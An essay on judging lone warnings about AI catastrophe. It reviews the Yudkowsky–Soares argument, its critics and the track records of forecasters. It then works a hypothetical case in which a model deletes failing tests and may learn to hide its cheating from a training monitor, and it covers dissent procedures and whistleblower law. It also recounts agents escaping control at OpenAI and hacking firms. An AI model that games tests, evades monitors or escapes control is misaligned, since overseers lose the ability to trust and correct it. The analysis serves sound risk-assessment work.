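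2. A superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, because that is how anyone gets difficult things done.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Developers train a system until it behaves well, but they do not choose what it ends up wanting.
4. Building such a system would be lethal, since it could outcompete people for resources and would have reason to stop them interfering.
5. Governments can prevent the catastrophe, but only with an aggressive response.

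The book compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having many descendants and produced people who use contraception. It adds that developers can't learn from a failed attempt if the failure kills everyone.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the argument, thinks evolution is a poor comparison because nothing was steering it towards a goal, whereas developers can watch how a system behaves in many situations and change its training. Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn useful things before then, because weaker systems will fail in instructive ways and may also help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over to one that can outwit its makers. Most of the gap between 20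 percent and 95 percent seems to depend on this point.

Others dispute the last step of the argument. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that superintelligence is possible and may have bad goals, but doubts that it could wipe out humanity in the foreseeable future. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes years, and someone would probably notice preparations for a worldwide attack. This is a good objection to scenarios in which everyone dies by 2030, but it is weaker against the claim that people would permanently lose control, because a patient, useful system could let people do the building for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, another critic, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

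Near-certainty is also hard to reach through a chain of claims. If each of the four claims about AI had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 66 percent. To reach 95 percent, each would need a probability of almost 99 percent. Yudkowsky replies that people who break a prediction into steps tend to make each step too improbable and forget other routes to the same result. For instance, a system with the intended goals could still cause a disaster if a dictator chose those goals. That reply is reasonable, but anyone defending 95 percent still has to show that nearly all the routes lead to disaster.

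### Yudkowsky's record

People who can't evaluate these arguments themselves may look at the track record of the person making them. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's past forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He agreed that misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention, but argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more than they would to any other intelligent person's after long thought about the subject.

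Garfinkel's oldest example is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20 and expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) "no later than 2010". He thought that by default it would lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also designing a programming language for the purpose, and promised in its documentation concepts that nobody had seen before.

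The third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement who would find a few deep insights and write an AI able to improve its own code. He thought the world economy could then plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson expected progress to depend much more on computing power and accumulated content, roughly what people now call data. Neither foresaw today's systems, but those systems use enormous amounts of computing power and data, so Garfinkel thinks Hanson's view has held up better.

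Garfinkel's remaining examples concern the quality of Yudkowsky's arguments. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, when, in Garfinkel's view, the published case still had large gaps. That case relied heavily on the assumption that AI would become superhuman very suddenly, which many researchers have since come to doubt. Garfinkel also criticised a mathematical argument Yudkowsky used in 2016 to show that advanced AI would behave as if it were maximising something.

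Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer. He also said he should have explained how he found the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read old essays and mailing lists. He thought he might drop the mathematical example. But he stood by his main impression that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was a youthful essay, because few 20-year-olds help found an organisation on the belief that a new technology is about to kill everyone.

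One alignment researcher answered that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that people with no embarrassing forecasts have often made no important claims. The list also leaves out Yudkowsky's greatest success: he saw that AI could be dangerous at a time when almost nobody was working on the problem. Over the following decade, many people who had paid no attention to him moved towards his view. Yudkowsky also tends to report his impressions, while more cautious people report beliefs they have already adjusted towards everyone else's. Scoring both the same way penalises the person who supplied the new information.

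Garfinkel replied that originality and calibration are different virtues. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The first person to take an idea seriously may be attached to it and is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Many people now take AI risk seriously and want to know whether the chance of disaster is nearer 5 percent or 99 percent, and knowing who warned of it first does not settle that question.

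Both sides seem right about different things. Yudkowsky's originality is a strong reason to study his arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability. Two clearly failed forecasts are too few to measure anyone's calibration, especially when a critic selected them. But both closely resemble the present warning, because in each case he was confident that a technology nobody had built would soon transform or destroy the world. That is enough reason not to treat his 95 percent like an estimate from a weather forecaster with thousands of scored predictions.

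### The olympiad forecast

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question on which their predictions would differ. Yudkowsky expected AI to make sudden leaps, while Christiano expected fast but steadier progress. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

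AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If we take Christiano's figure as exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent, the result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Had AI failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a ratio of 92/84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky deserves credit for stating a number in advance and for coming closer than Christiano or the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

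Two to one is still weak evidence. An onlooker starting from even odds would need at least five such independent results to become 95 percent confident that Yudkowsky's general picture was the better one. The details don't clearly favour sudden leaps, because a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold the year before. The forecast also concerned AI's abilities, not its dangers.

### Dissenters who see little danger

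Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Measured in odds, his estimate is at least as far from the median researcher's 5 percent as Yudkowsky's 95 percent is. The median corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Yudkowsky's odds are 19 to 1, which is 361 times higher, while 0.01 percent is 1 to 9,999, about 526 times lower. Zero is a more common answer than near-certainty in the 2023 survey, but someone who demands extraordinary evidence from Yudkowsky should demand it from LeCun as well.

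LeCun argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and understand little about the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop a different kind of system. He expects engineers to build objectives and safeguards into AI systems and to improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from humans' evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

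The last argument does not address Yudkowsky's view that a system would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, not because it enjoys dominating. Some of LeCun's forecasts about language models have also been wrong. In January 2022 he said text would never teach a model that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. This example is as selective as Garfinkel's, and it is not evidence for or against LeCun's view that safeguards will work.

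In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because companies, laws and habits adapt slowly. They think people should worry about how much power an AI system has rather than how intelligent it is. People decide whether to connect a system to a power grid or a bank, and they can audit it, limit its access and use other systems to monitor it. They therefore favour making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

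Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI is harmless or that alignment is easy. In November 2025 they and some contributors to *AI 2027* published a list of points of agreement. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should put today's AI in charge of critical systems, and that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that will happen. O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers share Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook, but they collected survey responses in mid-2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone.

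### Why a head count settles little

Many of the people in these surveys did not form their opinions independently. In an extreme case, Kauk put the 2023 survey's extinction question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers'. But the models had probably learned from published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement is like that of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

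People do the same thing to a lesser degree. Garfinkel wrote partly in response to the alarm that followed an essay in which Yudkowsky announced, without much new argument, that humanity was doomed. He feared that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky, or to others who had deferred to him. One critic of the 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook and had suggested they read memos by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views, or even given their answers, before reading any of the memos.

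Self-selection can also raise the share of alignment researchers who think the risk is high, just as it can in the audience at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at about 50 percent before it began, ten times the researchers' median. Suppose that a fifth of AI researchers think the risk is high, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to take up alignment. About 71 percent of alignment researchers would then think the risk was high, even if none of them had learned anything from the work.

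Knowledge might explain part of the difference instead. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind AI safety. Of all the experts surveyed, 63 percent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Learning about these ideas might make people worry more, or people who aren't worried might see no reason to read about them. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

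Employment by AI companies is a more obvious source of bias, but its direction is unclear. Staff may play down the danger to protect their pay and shares. They may also exaggerate it, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and the technology critic Paris Marx accuses the industry of doing so. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, which seems unlikely to help sell its products. Field found that industry professionals agreed only slightly more than academics that people overstate the risks, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. That gap could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The few safety researchers averaged 1.57. In this survey, specialism was associated with a much larger difference in opinion than working in industry was.

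Finally, people who estimate the chance of extinction can't improve by checking their estimates against outcomes, as good weather forecasters do every day. This is one reason a person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) dismisses the numbers as "gut feeling".

Smaller incidents offer some feedback. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Suppose someone who thinks AI systems are mere tools would have given such an event a 10 percent chance by then, a moderately worried researcher 60 percent, and someone certain of doom 75 percent. The event favours the moderate over the first person by 6 to 1, but the person certain of doom over the moderate by only 1.25 to 1, because both expected AI systems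 to misbehave before anyone had learned to control them.

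## How to weigh a lone warning in practice

People who receive a warning rarely have time to settle the dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky. They can still make a defensible decision by estimating how likely the warning is to be right and weighing that estimate against the downsides of each response.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company wants its next model to stop cheating on programming tasks, where cheating includes deleting a test that the model's program fails. During training, a second AI system, the monitor, reads the model's work, and the model loses points whenever the monitor catches it cheating. Leila, a researcher at the company, warns that this method teaches the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Twelve colleagues who know the method disagree with her. The company plans to release the model in ten weeks, and Leila's manager has to decide what to do.

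### State the claim so that it could be shown false

The manager asks Leila what result would prove her wrong, because no experiment could refute the claim that the method is "dangerous". Leila predicts that if people check 500 tasks by hand, they will find that the model trained with the monitor cheated undetected at least twice as often as a model trained without it.

Writing this down also shows whether people really disagree. Some of the twelve may expect undetected cheating to double but think the increase will do no harm. Persuading them takes a different argument than persuading colleagues who expect cheating to fall.

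A precise claim can be too narrow. Leila could be wrong about these 500 tasks and still be right about larger models, so she should also say how much a negative result would lower her confidence in the broader worry.

### Choose a range of starting rates

A mistaken warning from a competent person can sound just as convincing as a correct one, so the manager needs to know how often such warnings come true. The company's records contain 60 earlier cases in which a qualified employee warned of a danger that most colleagues dismissed. Two of the warnings proved right, a base rate of 1 in 30.

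That figure is unreliable because it rests on only two cases, and the company probably recorded some warnings as false because nobody looked into them. The manager might get 1 in 10 by counting only warnings about training methods, or 1 in 300 by counting every complaint. Someone who already wants a particular verdict can pick the comparison that produces it, so the manager settles on the whole range before she reads Leila's evidence.

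### Count independent opinions and check what they are about

The manager asks each of the twelve colleagues what they looked at. Nine relied on one report by the team that designed the method, and a tenth trusts the head of research, who read the same report. The other two ran their own experiments, so the majority has about three separate sources. Two other people support Leila, but they have read only her memo, so her side has one source. The formula for correlated errors could refine this count, but the manager would have to guess the correlation.

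Cotton-Barratt points out that when people who formed their own views change their minds, the people who defer to them may take a while to catch up. So it is worth asking the team that wrote the report whether they still believe it.

The base rate already accounts for an ordinary majority, so the manager should not adjust again for the number of people in it. She would start nearer 1 in 300 if this majority were unusually independent, and nearer 1 in 10 if everyone were repeating one person. People often misjudge their own independence, so she gets better answers by asking what data they used and when they made up their minds.

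She also checks whether anyone has studied Leila's exact claim. The designers reported that the monitor caught 90 percent less cheating after training. But the monitor would catch less whether the model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it, so the finding does little to settle the dispute. The two colleagues who ran experiments measured how well the model's programs worked. None of the twelve has looked for undetected cheating.

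This is a reason to start above 1 in 30, unless the majorities in the company's records usually had similar gaps. The manager thinks they did, so she keeps 1 in 30 as her central figure. A dissenter can exploit this check by describing a claim so precisely that nobody could have studied it, so she asks whether research on similar penalties would apply to this one.

### Score the evidence and the dissenter's whole record

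Leila has a small demonstration of the problem that anyone at the company can reproduce in an afternoon. The manager estimates that 40 percent of correct warnings come with a demonstration this good, compared with 10 percent of mistaken ones, so the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 4. An outside laboratory wrote its own code and found the effect in one of the two models it tried. The manager thinks that result is three times as likely if Leila is right as it is if she is wrong.

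To judge Leila's record, the manager lists every warning Leila has given, because listing only the memorable ones would be misleading. Leila has given four, and all were false alarms. The manager thinks such a record is half as common among people whose latest warning is right as among people whose latest warning is wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5.

Starting from odds of 1:29, the calculation is

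1/29 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6/29,

which is a probability of 6/35, or about 17 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. If the outside laboratory had only rerun Leila's code, any bug in the code would have misled both of them. If such a rerun succeeds 90 percent of the time when the warning is right and 75 percent of the time when it is wrong, its ratio is 1.2 instead of 3, and the final probability is about 8 percent. If most of the 60 earlier warnings came from people with several false alarms behind them, the base rate already reflects that history, and the factor of 0.5 would count it again.

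The ratios are guesses, so it helps if two people estimate them separately and then compare. If the manager had halved both ratios that favour Leila, the answer would have been about 5 percent.

### Compare the result with the cost of each response

Suppose that releasing a model that hides its cheating would cost the company and its customers 100 units. Running Leila's 500-task test costs 1 unit, and cancelling the training method costs 20. Either step would avert half the loss, because the test might miss the problem and cancelling would not stop rival companies from using the method.

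Under the threshold rule for precautions, a response is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the response's cost divided by the loss it would avert. Testing the model is therefore worthwhile if the probability is above 1/50, or 2 percent, and cancelling the method is worthwhile if it is above 20/50, or 40 percent. At 17 percent, the company should test the model but not cancel the method.

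| Starting rate | Chance that Leila is right | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40% | Test; cancelling would only break even |
| 1 in 30 | 17% | Test |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | Test |
| 1 in 300 | 2% | Testing roughly breaks even |

Two people could therefore agree on the test even if their starting rates differ by a factor of nearly thirty, but the choice of rate becomes decisive near either end of the range.

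The rule gives the wrong answer if it leaves out a cost. These figures assume that the company could repair the model cheaply once it found the fault. If the only remedy were to abandon the method, at a cost of 20 units, even a perfect test would save just 30 units when Leila was right, and the threshold would rise to 1/30, or 3.3 percent. False positives would raise the threshold further.

People may disagree even more about the size of the loss than about its probability. If Leila puts the loss at 1,000 units, the threshold for cancelling falls to 4 percent, and she will want to cancel if there is no time for a test. The manager should therefore ask people for their probability and their estimate of the loss separately. Otherwise colleagues may spend weeks arguing about the evidence when they actually disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

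### Set a date and an observation that would change the verdict

A plan to "look into it" can easily remain unfinished until after the release. The manager names someone to run the test within four weeks, which leaves six weeks to act on the result. She also gets everyone to agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

Suppose the test detects hidden cheating 80 percent of the time when it exists and wrongly reports it 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 8, raising the probability of cheating from 17 to 62 percent, which is high enough to justify cancelling the method if no cheaper repair works. A negative result multiplies the odds by 2/9, lowering the probability to about 4 percent, which is still high enough to justify a second, different test at the same price. If the second test is equally accurate and also negative, the probability falls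 to 1 percent, and the company should release the model unless new evidence appears.

Warnings about hidden misbehaviour are harder to check, because a model that hides its cheating from a monitor might also hide it from a test. If the test caught only 30 percent of such models, a negative result would lower the probability only from 17 to 14 percent. The company can estimate the detection rate by training some models to conceal cheating and seeing how many the test catches. That estimate could be too high, since a model that learned concealment on its own may be harder to catch.

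### What organisations can do beforehand

The manager had to work out afterwards who had copied whom. This would have been easier if everyone had written down their impressions before the first meeting and said when they were relying on someone else. Cotton-Barratt says the people others might defer to bear much of the responsibility for encouraging independent views. Here, the head of research could help by speaking last.

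When leaders need everyone to follow a plan, Cotton-Barratt also advises them to ask for that openly, because otherwise people often face social pressure to believe in the plan. Leila could then help train the model while still telling colleagues that the method is a mistake.

Publishing dissents, with dangerous or confidential details removed, lets outsiders check them. It also builds the records people need to estimate base rates, provided the organisation also publishes the dissents that turned out to be wrong.

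Money for replication should go first to people who will write their own code and do not report to the team that designed the method. In Leila's case, the outside result counted for a factor of 3 instead of 1.2 because it came from separate code. Before anyone knows the result, the organisation should agree to publish it.

### A formal procedure for dissent

Nuclear safety offers a detailed model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes how the agency's employees and contractors can challenge a position it has already adopted. The dissenter submits a written statement explaining the existing position, how their own view differs, what could happen if the agency ignores that view, and what the agency could do instead.

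A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case, and one member should come from a list the dissenter supplies. Panel members should have no authority over the dissenter and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They first try to agree with the dissenter on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for them to answer a different question from the one the dissenter raised.

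The panel is not supposed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives, whereas Leila's manager counted her false alarms. The difference is reasonable because specialists with time to examine the evidence need a track record less. The panel's rule also makes it harder to dismiss an unpopular colleague. Without the factor of 0.5, Leila's chance of being right would be 29 percent, and the company should still test without cancelling.

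The procedure's main weakness is that the panel only advises, and the director of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to its commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. Dissenters can ask for their case file to be made public, but management decides whether to release it. They still have to carry out tasks that follow from a decision they oppose.

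The agency used to aim to finish the procedure in 135 business days, more than six months, which would be too slow to help a company releasing a model in ten weeks. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency cut the target in March 2026 to between 11 and 21 business days. It now first ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, and the staff who handle a case work on nothing else until they finish.

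Full-time reviewers seem a clear improvement. The early ranking is riskier, because the dissenter and the agency may be disagreeing about how serious the danger is. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, told Nuclear News that many past disputes had not been very significant for safety. Staff use the agency's formal procedures about ten times a year or less. They may settle most disagreements informally, or they may fear the consequences of raising one formally.

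### Legal protection for AI company staff

An employee whose company ignores a warning may want to take it to the government. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of the financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 because he refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

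OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by three advocates for whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The public accounts do not settle who is right, but other employees may well become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

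As of August 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private employees generally cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts. A dangerous training method may be legal, so a worker who reports it may not be protected. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

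California already gives whistleblowers at AI companies some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyses a state law from September 2025 that covers developers of the most powerful models. Any employee can report a violation of the law, such as a materially false statement by a large developer about its safety measures. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model escaping its developer's control.

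Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to the board. The state can fine a company that retaliates at most $10,000 per violation, although the employee can also sue for damages. The law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. An amendment removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

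Leila could probably use the internal channel, since her work concerns safety. It is less clear whether the law would protect her if she went outside the company. Under the California law, a model deceiving its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Her demonstration is such a test, so the company need not report it as an incident. She could still be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the method created a catastrophic risk, but she would have to judge whether a 17 percent chance of hidden cheating amounts to such a risk. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward.

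New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### AI forecasters as a further opinion

The manager could also ask an AI system how likely Leila is to be right. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best one, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024, so it grows less reliable with time.

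The difference was also small in a live contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so asking more AI systems does not replace choosing good ones.

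These results come mostly from questions unlike Leila's. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that supplies human forecasts, objects that the test includes questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, while the firm's clients ask about new risks with little data. The firm has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is sound. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The manager's question about what would happen if she cancelled the method is conditional. AI forecasters, like people, also tend to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one shortly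 afterwards.

An AI forecast may also repeat opinions the manager has already heard. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between one older model's forecasts and market prices. *The copier line* found that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster that copies the market adds nothing for someone who has seen the price. Leila's warning has no market price, but an AI system that reads the twelve colleagues' opinions could copy those instead. The manager should first give it only the experimental results and ask for an estimate.

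Suppose the AI system's estimate is 8 percent. It is based on the same evidence, so she shouldn't multiply it into the odds. Both 8 and 17 percent lie between the thresholds of 2 and 40 percent, so the two estimates lead to the same decision. If they fell on opposite sides of a threshold, she would look for the piece of evidence that the AI system had scored differently.

AI systems may be more useful for particular steps. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks they have an advantage at looking up data and establishing base rates, so the manager could have one search the company's records for similar warnings. It could also forecast the result of the 500-task test, and she would know within four weeks how accurate the forecast was. After a few dozen such forecasts, she would have a record of the system's accuracy on questions close to the ones she cares about. But she should not rely on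 a model trained with the disputed method, because if Leila is right, it may have learned to hide the problem the manager is asking about.
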